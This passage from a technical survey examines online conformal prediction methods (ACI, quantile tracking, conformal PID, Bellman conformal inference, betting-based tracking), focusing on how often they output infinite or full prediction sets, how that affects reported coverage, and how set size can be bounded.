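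With the autoregressive model, clipped ACI had an average set size of 19.5 at the default steps and 44.9 at the larger ones, compared with 17.6 and 28.4 for the tracker. Both methods had coverage of 89.4% at the default steps and 89.8% at the larger ones. The tracker's average set size was smaller in all eight combinations of forecaster and step, although the difference was only 0.1 with Theta at the default steps. With Prophet and the Transformer at the larger steps, the tracker also had better coverage, at 89.7% for each forecaster compared with 88.4% for clipped ACI.

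The clipped results also give a rough idea of how many infinite sets were necessary. With the autoregressive model and larger steps, clipping lowered ACI's coverage only from 90.0% to 89.8%, although at least half of the original sets were infinite. If clipping left the levels roughly unchanged, the clipped set would have missed the price in fewer than 1% of the cases where the original set was infinite. Zaffran and colleagues similarly found that when a larger step gave an infinite interval, a smaller step's interval usually covered the outcome.

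Infinite sets contributed more to coverage when the forecasts were poor. With the Transformer at the default steps, only 5% to 10% of the sets were infinite, but capping them lowered coverage by 1.6 percentage points. So between about a sixth and a third of the infinite sets contained the price but would have missed it if capped.

### Electricity demand

The electricity data are half-hourly figures for New South Wales from 1996, with demand scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster predicted a whole day at a time and was refitted only once a day. On these data, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared ACI with their full method, conformal PID. Conformal PID tracks the threshold, and also uses the running total of past misses and a second forecasting model, the scorecaster, which predicts the next threshold.

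| | ACI, autoregressive | PID, autoregressive | ACI, Transformer | PID, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Average size | ∞ | 0.177 | ∞ | 0.174 |
| Median size | 0.406 | 0.178 | 0.426 | 0.175 |
| 90% quantile of size | 0.672 | 0.236 | ∞ | 0.233 |
| 95% quantile of size | ∞ | 0.252 | ∞ | 0.249 |

ACI and PID have practically the same coverage, but ACI's median interval spans about two fifths of the range of demand and is longer than at least 95% of the PID intervals. Based on the quantiles, between 5% and 10% of ACI's sets are infinite with the autoregressive model, and between 10% and 25% with the Transformer.

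This gap is weak evidence about quantile tracking on its own. Demand follows a daily pattern, and Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the scorecaster, whose seasonal component can correct errors that recur at the same time each day. They expect gains this large only when the original forecaster is imperfect.

*Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) supports that reading. On German electricity data, prediction sets from PID with a Theta scorecaster had an average width of 213, compared with 255 for ACI, at almost equal coverage. Without the scorecaster, PID's sets were wider than ACI's. The scorecaster did not help on the other three series in that benchmark.

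### Steadily rising scores

In one artificial test, which uses a sequence of noisy, rising scores, the tracker covered between 73.5% and 89.2% of the scores, depending on its step size. A method that takes a fixed quantile of the scores in a trailing window covered only 0.9%. ACI covered 89.9% with γ = 0.1 and 87.9% with γ = 0.005.

ACI performs better on coverage alone. But its finite thresholds, like those of the trailing window, come from past scores, which are nearly always too low here. If its finite sets missed as often as the trailing window's, about 90% of its sets must have been infinite. The true share may be somewhat lower, because ACI can also use the largest past score as its threshold, and noise will sometimes have made that score high enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues plot the thresholds for this test but give no set sizes.

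Coverage differed little between the methods on the real series. With the autoregressive forecaster, the trailing window covered between 87.5% and 88.3% on three share prices and the Delhi temperatures, and 90.5% on electricity demand. ACI and the tracker stayed between 89.2% and 90.4% on all five series, except when their steps were zero or nearly zero. Some of the ACI runs consisted largely of infinite sets, which these coverage figures do not show.

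### What a coverage figure hides

Suppose that a share f of the sets is full and that overall coverage is 1 − α. Full sets always hit, so if the remaining sets have coverage c, then

1 − α = f + (1 − f)c, which gives c = (1 − α − f)/(1 − f).

If overall coverage is 90% and a tenth of the prediction sets are full, the rest have 88.9% coverage. If half are full, the rest have 80% coverage, so they have twice the miss rate the user asked for. Coverage of the rest falls to 60% when three quarters are full, and to zero when 90% are full, as on the record-breaking sequence.

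In the Amazon and electricity experiments, the two ends of each interval move separately, so an interval can have infinite length without including every outcome. For example, an interval from $300 to infinity misses if the price falls to $290. If f counts every interval of infinite length, the formula gives only a lower limit for coverage on the other rounds.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, each end is infinite 45% of the time, independently of the other, so about 20% of the intervals are the whole line, 50% are half-lines and 30% are finite. Each end misses on 5% of all rounds, or 9.1% of the rounds on which it is finite. A finite interval can miss at either end, so its coverage is about 82%. Treating the half-lines as whole lines, which never miss, would give 67%.

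### Figures that a comparison should include

The share of full sets is the most important figure to report alongside coverage. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) reports the fraction of infinite intervals in a separate column. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists the miss rate, the share of full sets and the share of empty sets side by side. In its test on Californian housing data, a version of ACI with a ridge regression model missed 9.84% of outcomes, and 1.94% of its sets were full. Excluding the full sets lowers coverage only slightly, from 90.16% to just under 90%. Where the two ends of an interval are adjusted separately, half-lines should also be counted separately.

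Reports of set size should include the median and some upper quantiles, with infinite sets counted as infinite. With the autoregressive model and default step sizes, the median alone would have made ACI and the tracker look equal. The upper quantiles show how long the worst intervals are and, as in the Amazon results, roughly how many are infinite.

*Beyond Conformal Predictors* instead averages the width over finite intervals only. This average is useful when reported with the share of infinite intervals but misleading without it. Suppose 90 intervals have width 5 and 10 have width 50, for an average of 9.5. If a method replaces the 10 wide intervals with infinite ones, the average over finite intervals drops to 5, even though the output has become less informative.

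The Winkler score, which Du and colleagues report for the Amazon series, has the same problem. It is the interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, a penalty that grows with the distance between them. A single infinite interval makes the average score infinite, but leaving such intervals out removes any penalty for them.

Coverage on the rounds without a full set shows how far the user can trust the informative sets. Readers can calculate it from the formula if they know the share of full sets and the overall coverage, but with half-lines the experimenter has to count it directly.

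An overall miss rate does not show when the misses happened, so the longest run of misses is also useful. In a test on Google's share price, Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the tracker a deliberately small step, 0.01 times the highest recent score. With the Theta forecaster, coverage was 89.1%, which looks acceptable, but the tracker missed on 58 trading days in a row, or nearly three months. With the Transformer, the longest run was 106 days. The longest run depends on a single episode, so a measure of local coverage is a good supplement. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) reports how much the miss rate varies across moving windows of about 500 rounds.

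### How far the results generalise

Angelopoulos and colleagues set the step sizes by rules of thumb and say that more rigorous tuning is possible. To make its comparison fair, *Bellman Conformal Inference* uses two fixed step sizes for ACI, one for tight control of local coverage and one for loose control, and tunes the competing methods separately for each case.

The default steps in the Amazon test are not matched in this way. With the autoregressive model, ACI's longest run of misses was six days and the tracker's was three, so the tracker was correcting faster. The larger steps give a fairer comparison because the longest run was two days for both methods. With those steps, ACI's median was infinite and the tracker's was 18.6, so the tracker's advantage does not depend on the mismatch.

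Results for one method on one series can also vary widely between papers. Wu and colleagues report that their error-quantified method keeps coverage at the target level on their datasets, which include the Amazon series. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) reports only 83% coverage for the same method on that series with an autoregressive model, and an average width of 14.94. Different step sizes and other settings presumably explain the gap. The narrow intervals are not an improvement, because coverage fell short of the 90% target. A modified version in the same paper reached 90% coverage with an average width of 17.67, close to the tracker's 2023 result of 17.6 at 89.4% coverage.

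The choice of forecasters also limits these experiments, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as illustrative. They did not look for the best available models. On Amazon's price, at the default steps, the tracker's median interval was more than three times as long with the Transformer as with the three-lag autoregressive model. A better forecaster would have smaller and less persistent errors, which should make long runs of misses rarer. It would not necessarily remove ACI's infinite sets, because with the larger step these were most common with the two best forecasters.

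Interval sizes also depend on the share price. Amazon's shares cost less than $50 in 2006 and more than $1,000 by the end of the charts, so a $20 interval was wide relative to the price at the start and narrow by the end. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding* places a shift at around step 2,300, after which its intervals widen. The average and the upper quantiles therefore mostly describe the last few years. Dividing each interval's length by the current price would make the early and late years comparable.

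Much of this literature uses the same few series. Wu and colleagues evaluated their method on the Amazon, Google, New South Wales and Delhi data, and Du and colleagues still used the Amazon series with Prophet in 2026. Each series is a single history, so it provides far fewer independent tests of how a method handles a shift than its thousands of daily forecasts suggest.

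## Unbounded scores and why full sets cannot be ruled out

Quantile tracking guarantees coverage only if the scores have an upper bound. A share price or a death count has no obvious maximum, so neither does the error of a forecast. For such outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose error integration, which sets the threshold from the excess of misses so far,

E_t = (number of misses in the first t rounds) − αt.

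The threshold for the next round is q_{t+1} = r_t(E_t), where the user chooses the function r_t. Suppose that all scores lie between −b and b, where b may be infinite. The function must then satisfy a saturation condition:

- If E_t ≥ c·h(t), then r_t(E_t) ≥ b.
- If E_t ≤ −c·h(t), then r_t(E_t) ≤ −b.

Here c is a positive constant, and h(t) never decreases but grows more slowly than t. Once the excess reaches c·h(t), the threshold is therefore at least as high as every possible score. Quantile tracking is the special case r_t(x) = ηx, with a constant limit of b/η excess misses. A growing limit allows a larger excess, so it forces corrections less often.

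### The guarantee and its proof

Proposition 2 of the same paper states that, for every T,

|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (c·h(T) + 1)/T.

The proof shows by induction that the excess E_T is never more than c·h(T) + 1:

1. After one round the excess is at most 1 − α, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds after round T − 1. If the excess is then above c·h(T − 1), the threshold is at least as high as every possible score. Round T is a hit, and the excess falls by α.
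3. If the excess is at or below c·h(T − 1), a miss on round T raises it by 1 − α, to less than c·h(T − 1) + 1.
4. Since h never decreases, E_T is at most c·h(T) + 1 in both cases.

The same reasoning in reverse gives the lower bound, and dividing by T gives the result. Because h(T)/T shrinks to zero, the miss rate approaches α.

As in the proof for ACI, step 2 requires a set that is certain to contain the outcome. If the scores are unbounded, b is infinite, so r_t must be infinite once the excess reaches the limit. If r_t took only finite values, the next score could exceed the threshold on every round. Angelopoulos and colleagues give r_t(x) = ηx/√t as an example that guarantees coverage only for bounded scores.

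### When the tangent integrator reaches infinity

Their default choice is the tangent integrator,

r_t(x) = K_I · tan(x · log(t) / (t · C_sat)),

which they define as plus or minus infinity when the angle is outside the range from −π/2 to π/2. The constant K_I puts the correction on the scale of the scores, and C_sat determines how much excess the method tolerates. The threshold becomes infinite when

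E_t > (π/2) · C_sat · t / log(t).

For t = 1,000 and C_sat = 1, the right side is 1.571 × 1,000 / 6.908, or about 227. The method can therefore output an infinite set only after missing about 327 times in 1,000 rounds, about 227 more than the expected 100.

The correction grows slowly at first as excess misses accumulate, then very steeply. The threshold at t = 1,000 shows this if K_I is set to 4.5 °C, the largest calibration error of the temperature model. An excess of 100 misses gives a threshold of 3.7 °C, 200 gives 23.5 °C, 220 gives 88 °C, and 228 gives an infinite threshold.

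On well-behaved data, this almost never happens. If each round has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the number of misses in 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 9.5, so an excess of 227 is 24 standard deviations above the mean. Even after a sudden shift, a method that was exactly on target for 1,000 rounds would need 321 more misses in a row to produce an infinite set, whereas ACI with γ = 0.005 needs only 23 from its starting level. The method's limit is much lower early on, when six misses in the first six rounds are enough.

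This tolerance makes the guarantee weak. With C_sat = 1, Proposition 2 limits the coverage error to 23 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 17 after 10,000, compared with 18 and 1.8 points for ACI with γ = 0.005. The guarantee protects even less against sets that are too large. With α = 0.1, a method that never missed would not reach the lower limit, which forces an empty set, until about round 6.6 million.

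A smaller C_sat strengthens the guarantee but brings on the infinite set sooner. To keep the coverage error within δ after T rounds, Proposition 2 requires

C_sat = (2/π) · log(T) · (δ − 1/T).

For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.22, and the set then becomes infinite at an excess of 49 misses instead of 227. The formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for this purpose rounds δ·log(T) up to a whole number. It gives 0.54 for the same inputs, which allows an error of about 12 percentage points instead of 5.

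### Adding a forecast of the threshold

Error integration works poorly on its own because it produces a high threshold only while there is an excess of misses. To hold the temperature model's threshold at 3.2 °C at t = 1,000, the integrator above needs an excess of about 90 misses, which lowers coverage to 81%. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set the tracker's step to zero and left only the integrator to adjust the threshold, coverage on five real series ranged from 70.8% to 89.8%.

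They therefore add the integrator's correction to another estimate of the threshold:

q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(E_t).

The estimate q̂_{t+1} can come from quantile tracking or from a scorecaster, the second forecasting model in conformal PID. The coverage guarantee holds for any scorecaster, even an inaccurate one. Subtracting q̂ from both the score and the threshold doesn't change whether each set covers the outcome, and the new threshold is r_t(E_t), so Proposition 2 applies. If the scores are bounded, the score minus q̂ can be as large as twice that bound, and r_t must reach this larger value.

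With quantile tracking as the estimate, the integrator can correct a step size that is too small. In a test on Google's share price with a deliberately small step, the integrator cut the longest run of misses from 58 days to 6 with the Theta forecaster and from 106 to 10 with the Transformer. It also raised the Transformer's coverage from 81.7% to 89.7% and cut its average set size from 281 to 108. All the average sizes are finite, so the integrator never produced an infinite set in this test.

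A scorecaster can prevent misses that the tracker and the integrator only react to, so the excess is less likely to reach its limit. On the artificial sequence of rising scores, with a step multiplier of 0.05, the integrator raised the tracker's coverage from 73.5% to 84.6%. With a scorecaster added, coverage was between 90.1% and 90.4% at every step size.

When the errors have no predictable pattern, however, a scorecaster only adds noise. It lowered coverage from 89.4% to 87.7% on Amazon's share price with the autoregressive forecaster and the default step. Angelopoulos and colleagues advise users to design a scorecaster as carefully as the original forecaster, and to consider not using one.

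### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The strongest case for a scorecaster comes from weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in US states, made four weeks ahead, from late 2020 to 2022. The original forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble, which combined many models and was used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in its official communications. Most of these models ignored connections between states. Angelopoulos and colleagues trained a scorecaster on the latest forecast errors, case counts and death counts from all 50 states, and combined it with the tangent integrator, aiming for 80% coverage.

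| State | Coverage: ensemble, PID | Average interval length (deaths): ensemble, PID | Longest run of misses (weeks): ensemble, PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 82%, 86% | 625, 858 | 6, 2 |
| New York | 78%, 85% | 310, 472 | 8, 3 |
| Texas | 75%, 85% | 556, 827 | 7, 2 |

The largest gain came in the winter wave of 2020–21, when the ensemble repeatedly predicted too few deaths. In one ten-week stretch in California, the ensemble's intervals missed eight times and conformal PID's missed three times. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the wave reached most states at similar times, so the scorecaster could learn from errors in other states.

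Conformal PID achieved this without infinite intervals, but its intervals were 37% to 52% longer on average, and its coverage was above the target in all three states. Some of the improvement may come from the extra length alone. Comparing conformal PID with the ensemble's intervals lengthened by a constant factor would show how much the scorecaster contributed.

With a four-week horizon, the last resort also comes later, because several intervals are already fixed when the excess reaches its limit. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) extends conformal PID to forecasts h steps ahead, where each update responds to the set issued h steps earlier. By the same induction as above, the excess can then pass its limit by up to h misses instead of one, so the bound for forecasts four weeks ahead becomes (c·h(T) + 4)/T.

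### Why every guaranteed method needs full sets

No method can rule out full sets without giving up the coverage guarantee. Suppose an adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. If the set leaves out any label, the adversary picks that label. Only full sets then contain the outcome, so coverage equals the share of rounds with full sets. To guarantee 90% coverage in the long run, a method must therefore output full sets on at least 90% of rounds against this adversary.

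The adversary doesn't need to see the sets. ACI, quantile tracking and error integration are deterministic, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the forecasting model can work out each set in advance and choose an outcome outside it. The method fails in the same way on the resulting fixed sequence. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the term "oblivious adversary" for one who selects the whole sequence in advance.

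If a method guarantees a miss rate within ε of α after T rounds, at least a share 1 − α − ε of its sets must be full on such a sequence. With α = 0.1, the bounds for the three methods give the following:

- **ACI** with γ = 0.005 must output full sets on at least 86% of the first 5,000 rounds. The record-breaking sequence is a simple example.
- **Quantile tracking** with scores between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05 must do so on at least 88% of the first 1,000 rounds. The wildlife camera that photographs only the species ranked last is an example.
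- **The tangent integrator** with C_sat = 1 must do so on about 67% of the first 1,000 rounds, 73% of the first 10,000 and 79% of the first million. The share approaches 90% very slowly because the method tolerates so many excess misses.

Conversely, a method that never outputs a full set cannot guarantee any coverage. Quantile tracking on unbounded scores always has a finite threshold, so some sequence makes it miss on every round. The same is true of AgACI when outcomes are unbounded, because it replaces infinite interval ends with finite values fixed in advance. This partly settles the question that Zaffran and colleagues left open, since it shows that AgACI's coverage does not approach the target on every sequence unless the outcomes are known to stay within those values.

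A method can still output full sets only on the rounds that require them. Gui and colleagues start from split conformal prediction and switch to a full set only when one more miss would push the excess above the permitted limit. On those rounds, any other set could break the guarantee. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* points out that if the limit allows no excess, the first nine sets must be full on every sequence for α = 0.1.

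Other papers make similar impossibility statements for a single round. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that, without assumptions about the data, only trivial methods with infinite intervals can guarantee coverage at a given time. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, observes that a predictor for arbitrary data essentially has to output the whole space. The adversary argument above extends this to the long-run average. Srinivas also proves that any method whose coverage approaches the target on arbitrary sequences must, in the worst case, output sets much larger than the best fixed interval.

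### What the argument leaves open

The argument concerns the worst sequence for each method, and real data are rarely that difficult, so it does not show that a particular full set was necessary. For example, when ACI was used with the autoregressive forecaster on Amazon's share price, capping its infinite intervals hardly changed its coverage.

Randomness that the adversary cannot see partly removes the need for full sets. A classifier with ten labels could leave out one label at random on each round. The set would contain the true label with probability 90%, whatever that label was, and would never be full. Srinivas likewise notes that a random subset of the outcomes can achieve single-round coverage.

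But these sets are barely more informative than full ones, and no method can do much better on every sequence. If the true labels are drawn uniformly at random, the probability that a set contains the true label equals the fraction of all labels in the set, so 90% coverage requires sets that contain 90% of the labels on average.

Randomness helps even less for intervals on the whole real line. An adversary who knows the method's probabilities can choose an outcome so extreme that a finite interval would almost certainly miss it. At least 90% of the intervals must then have infinite length in the long run.

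Assumptions about the data are more useful, and they can be much weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the temperature model's error never exceeds its previous maximum by more than 0.01 °C. A prediction set with a threshold 0.01 °C above the largest past error then always contains the true temperature, so this threshold can replace the infinite one in the proofs for both ACI and error integration. The guarantee then holds without infinite sets, but only as long as the assumption is true.

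## Making set size part of the objective

ACI, quantile tracking and error integration control the number of misses but not the size of the sets. Other methods minimize size directly or have a guarantee about it. Such a guarantee must compare size to a benchmark, because even a very long interval may be the shortest that the data allow.

### The best fixed interval in hindsight

Srinivas compares a method with the shortest fixed interval that would have met the target. On each of T rounds, the method outputs an interval within [0, 1] and then receives a point in that range. The setup has no forecasting model, although the points could be a model's errors. Let OPT(α) be the length of the shortest interval that contains at least a share 1 − α of the T points. The method's approximation factor, μ, is its average interval length divided by OPT(α).

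Suppose the points are 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.47, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.95, and α = 0.1. The fixed interval may leave out one point, and it is shortest when it leaves out 0.95. It then runs from 0.31 to 0.52, so OPT(0.1) = 0.21. The rule that outputs nine full sets and one empty set has exactly 90% coverage, but its average length is 0.9, about 4.3 times OPT(0.1).

A fixed interval can be shorter on average than one that changes every round, because its misses can be concentrated in the rounds that need long intervals. Suppose 90% of the points are uniform between 0 and 0.01, and the other 10% are uniform between 0 and 1. The fixed interval from 0 to 0.01 covers just over 90% of the points. A method that knew each round's distribution in advance and had 90% coverage on every round would need lengths of 0.009 and 0.9, which average 0.098, about ten times the length of the fixed interval.

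Srinivas concludes that methods which aim for the target on each round cannot, in general, compete on length. The comparison also rewards a method for giving up coverage on volatile rounds, but in a market crash those are the rounds on which a user most needs it.

### Searching for the right length

Srinivas's algorithm for arbitrary sequences takes three settings besides α: the number of rounds T, a stretching factor μ greater than 3, and a minimum width below which shorter intervals bring no credit. It starts with the single point 0 and then works as follows:

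1. Keep the current interval as long as it would have missed at most αT of all the points so far.
2. When it exceeds that number, find the shortest interval that would have missed at most αT of them.
3. Stretch this interval about its centre by the factor μ, or further if it is still shorter than μ times the minimum width. Output the part between 0 and 1.

The best fixed interval misses at most αT points in the whole sequence, so it is always a candidate in step 2, and the shortest candidate is never longer than OPT(α). Every output therefore has length at most μ times the larger of OPT(α) and the minimum width.

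Each interval causes at most αT + 1 misses before the algorithm replaces it, so the total number of misses depends on the number of replacements. After 2αT + 1 rounds, any two candidates share at least one past point, because each has missed at most αT. A new candidate also contains a point outside the stretched interval it replaces, so it must span the whole margin on one side. Each stretched interval is therefore at least (μ − 1)/2 times as long as the last. Since no interval needs to be longer than the whole range, the replacements soon stop.

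With μ = 5 and a minimum width of 0.001, the length at least doubles each time, and the proof bounds the number of misses by about 13αT. For α = 0.1 this is more than T, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90% coverage, a user would have to set α to about 0.008, and the algorithm would then be compared with an interval that covers 99.2% of the points. The algorithm may do better in practice, but it always predicts the single point 0 for about the first αT rounds and misses on nearly all of them.

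The algorithm can output the full range only if μ times OPT(α) is at least 1. With μ = 5, that requires OPT(α) to be at least 0.2, as it is in the ten-point example. If a much shorter interval contains most of the data, full sets never occur. An adversary who always picks a point outside the interval can still force full sets, but only by scattering the points so widely that no short interval contains most of them.

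### Why short intervals cost extra misses

Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do much better on arbitrary sequences. Suppose α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, so the best fixed interval may miss 100 points. The first 100 points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.0001, the next 100 between 0 and 0.01, and the next 100 between 0 and 1. After any of these phases, all remaining points may be below 0.000001.

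If the points shrink after the second phase, the best fixed interval leaves out that phase and has a length of at most 0.0001. A method that covered half of the second phase must have used intervals there with an average length of at least 0.005, which is 50 times as long. The same holds for the other two phases. During a phase, the method cannot predict whether the points will shrink or keep growing. If it always stays below 50 times the best length, it must on average miss at least half of every phase, or 150 points in all, and this total rises with the number of phases.

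The argument also applies to randomized methods and to sequences fixed in advance. If only the average length counts, the 50 in this example becomes 5, because the long intervals are needed on only a tenth of the rounds.

On exchangeable data, these sudden changes of scale are very unlikely, and the conflict disappears. Srinivas runs the same algorithm without stretching, and at each replacement picks the shortest interval whose past miss rate is at most α plus a small allowance for sampling error. Its expected maximum length is at most the larger of OPT(α) and the minimum width, plus 1/T². Its expected coverage falls short of 1 − α by an amount of order √(log T / T). Apart from unlucky samples, full sets then occur only when the best fixed interval is nearly the whole range.

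No single algorithm can have both guarantees. A method that is safe on arbitrary sequences has to allow for the scale shrinking later, which would turn the large points so far into outliers. The version for arbitrary sequences therefore accepts any interval with at most αT misses. With α = 0.1 and T = 1000, such an interval can have missed half of the first 200 points or a fifth of the first 500. Added up over all rounds, these allowances come to about αT(1 + ln(1/α)), or 33% of the rounds. Srinivas proves that any method that keeps its lengths within a modest factor of the best on every sequence must have some such excess, even on independent draws. *Simultaneous coverage and efficiency guarantee in online conformal prediction* (Vaze, 2026), cited in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, also addresses the two aims together.

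### Planning several rounds ahead

Bellman conformal inference (BCI) uses forecasts to decide on which rounds a miss would save the most length. It needs a model that gives an interval at every level for each of the next few rounds. Each day, it plans the levels for the next three days by minimizing

expected total length + λ_t · max{share of misses in the plan − α, 0},

where λ_t is the price of misses. It estimates the chance of a miss at each level from the last 100 rounds. It then applies only the first planned level and makes a new plan the next day.

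Suppose BCI plans for a single day, with α = 0.1 and normal temperature forecast errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The interval is 6.58 °C long at a level of 0.10 and 7.84 °C long at a level of 0.05. A miss adds 0.9λ_t to the objective, and the lower level avoids five misses in a hundred, so it reduces the average penalty by 0.045λ_t. This outweighs the extra 1.26 °C of length if λ_t is above 28. On a day with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the extra length doubles and λ_t must be above 56. With λ_t = 40, BCI would therefore choose 0.05 on the calm day and 0.10 on the volatile day. Like the best fixed interval in hindsight, it allows misses where coverage requires longer intervals.

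In a three-day plan, the first miss adds a penalty of 0.23λ_t and each further miss adds 0.33λ_t, so the best level for the second day depends on whether the first day was a miss. BCI therefore uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last day to solve six small problems, one for each possible combination of day and number of earlier misses.

The price follows the rule

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + γ(err_t − α).

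*Bellman Conformal Inference* guarantees coverage the same way ACI does. When λ_t reaches a fixed maximum, λ_max, the method outputs the full set, and when λ_t is zero or below, it outputs the empty set. If γ = cλ_max, the miss rate over any K consecutive rounds is within (c + 1)/(cK) of α. For c = 0.1, that is 1.1 percentage points over 1,000 rounds. At α = 0.1, the method is forced to output the full set for at most nine rounds in a row. On all other rounds, the planner avoids infinite intervals because any finite interval has a lower objective value.

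The experiments used about 15 years of daily returns and volatility for AMD, Amazon and Nvidia shares, and Google searches for "deep learning" from 2006 to 2011. With a step size of γ = 0.1, ACI produced what the paper calls "a moderate fraction" of infinite intervals, while BCI with a three-day horizon produced none in the main comparison. With γ = 0.008, neither method produced any. BCI had the shortest average length in most cases, but ACI had the shortest on volatility, where the forecasting model's own intervals were nearly calibrated. The lengths at γ = 0.008 are easier to interpret, because ACI's average at γ = 0.1 is finite only if the infinite intervals are left out or replaced.

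Longer horizons made unbounded intervals more common. With horizons of seven to nine days and tight coverage control, up to 5–6% of the intervals were unbounded for the Google searches and AMD's volatility, compared with under 1% for three days. This may be because one miss in a nine-day plan is a miss rate of 11%, barely above the target, so it adds only 0.01λ_t to the objective. λ_t must therefore rise much higher, and closer to λ_max, before the planner avoids that miss. The longer horizons shortened the intervals only slightly.

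*Bellman Conformal Inference* also proves that the plans are close to optimal when the forecasts are calibrated and the window of past rounds is long. With the experiments' 100-round window, however, the permitted loss at 90% confidence is at least 1.4λ_t, which is more than the largest possible penalty for misses, 0.9λ_t. The evidence for short intervals therefore comes from the experiments.

### Regret as an indirect limit on size

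More often, researchers limit size through regret on the quantile loss, which penalizes a threshold for overshooting the true score as well as for falling short. Full sets overshoot, so they add to the loss, but only slightly. If scores lie between 0 and D, quantile tracking with step size D/√T has regret of at most about D√T. In the earlier example, where the true score is D/2 on every round, each full set adds 0.05D to the regret when α = 0.1. A regret of D√T therefore allows 20√T full sets, which is 632 in 1,000 rounds or 2,000 in 10,000. This bound rules out a constant share of such full sets only in the long run.

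A method can also have low regret over the whole sequence while producing oversized sets for long stretches. Suppose the true score is D/4 in the first half and 3D/4 in the second. The best fixed threshold is 3D/4, so a method that always uses it has zero regret, even though its sets are much too large in the first half. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore bound strongly adaptive regret, the largest regret over any window of a given length. In a window within the first half, the threshold D/4 would have had no loss, so the same method has a regret of 0.05D per round.

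The strongly adaptive method runs many copies of a tracker, each for a limited period, and combines them. Each copy's step size shrinks as its squared coverage errors add up. For α = 0.1, the step size is about η/(0.3√t) after t rounds with coverage on target. Newly started copies have large steps and can follow a recent shift. The regret bounds hold for windows of all lengths at once, but they still allow individual full sets when the threshold reaches the upper bound of the scores.

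Low regret and correct coverage do not imply each other, as the alternating rule and the threshold slightly above every score showed. Liu and colleagues mention a general 2025 result to the same effect. However, low regret leads to correct coverage when the scores are independent draws from a distribution with a positive density around the correct quantile, because only thresholds near that quantile then have nearly minimal expected loss. The counterexample with a threshold just above the score needs many identical scores.

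Liu and colleagues show that a stronger quantity, linearized regret, does imply coverage on arbitrary sequences. It replaces each loss by its slope g_t = α − err_t, and the bound must hold for

Σ g_t(q_t − u)

at every fixed threshold u, including values far outside the range of the scores. The slopes add up to −E_T, where E_T is again the excess of misses. For scores between 0 and D, each product g_t·q_t is at least −D, because it is negative only when a positive threshold misses. It follows that

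u·E_T ≤ linearized regret + DT.

Suppose the regret grows like |u|√T, apart from logarithms. Setting u = DT and dividing by u shows that E_T is at most of order √T, so the excess miss rate shrinks to zero. A large negative u limits excess hits in the same way. A threshold that is always slightly above the score violates this regret bound, because the loss has slope α there on every round and the linearized regret against u = 0 grows in proportion to T.

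*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* derives coverage from a different regret, based on rewards for each candidate threshold. Its expected coverage falls below the target by at most (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3) after T rounds with M candidates. With 100 candidates, this bound is 53 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 5.3 after a million. Full sets would satisfy the bound because it limits only undercoverage, so the paper adds a separate bound on set size that depends on the classifier's highest probability. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) also makes average set size a second aim.

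### Betting instead of a step size

The regret bound D√T requires a step size based on D, which the user may not know. Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, remove the step size by treating the threshold as a bet. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A bet of q_t gains (1 − α)q_t if the round is a miss and loses αq_t if it is a hit. In the simpler of their two versions, the next threshold is

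q_{t+1} = W_t · E_t/(t + 1),

where W_t is the wealth after t rounds.

A run of misses increases both factors, so the threshold grows roughly exponentially. If every temperature error is 20 °C and α = 0.1, the thresholds are 0, 0.45, 0.84, 1.5, 2.5, 4.3, 7.4, 12.8 and 22.2, and the ninth covers the outcome. Quantile tracking with η = 0.45 would take 50 misses to reach 20 °C from zero. But the early thresholds are unstable. The first hit lowers the threshold to 18.2, so the next round is another miss. Each later result changes the fraction E_t/(t + 1) less, which steadies the threshold but can slow its response to a late shift.

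Podkopaev and colleagues prove a regret bound that is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. They prove separately that the miss rate approaches α if the scores are bounded and α is below one half. In their experiments, the method matched or came close to gradient descent with a carefully tuned step size. Like quantile tracking, it never outputs an infinite interval and has no coverage guarantee on unbounded scores. On bounded scores, however, it can output the full set when a bet reaches the upper bound.

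### Picking the smallest of several sets

A user with several conformal predictors may want to output the smallest set on each round, but this can destroy coverage. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, give an extreme example made entirely of trivial sets. On each round, one predictor chosen at random outputs the empty set and all the others output the full set. With ten predictors, each has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so its coverage is zero. Independent predictors have the same problem. If each of ten outputs the empty set with probability 0.1 and the full set otherwise, the smallest set is empty on 65% of rounds.

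Their remedy is to choose a set at random and limit how strongly the choice can depend on size. With K predictors, the basic version selects each one with probability at most e^η/K, where η ≥ 0 is a setting, and gives the smallest sets as much probability as this cap allows. If each predictor misses with probability at most α, the selected set misses with probability at most αe^η. With e^η = 2 and ten predictors, the method picks one of the five smallest sets, each with probability 0.2. Each predictor then needs 95% coverage to guarantee 90% after selection. Always picking the smallest set requires e^η = 10, so each predictor needs 99% coverage for the same guarantee.

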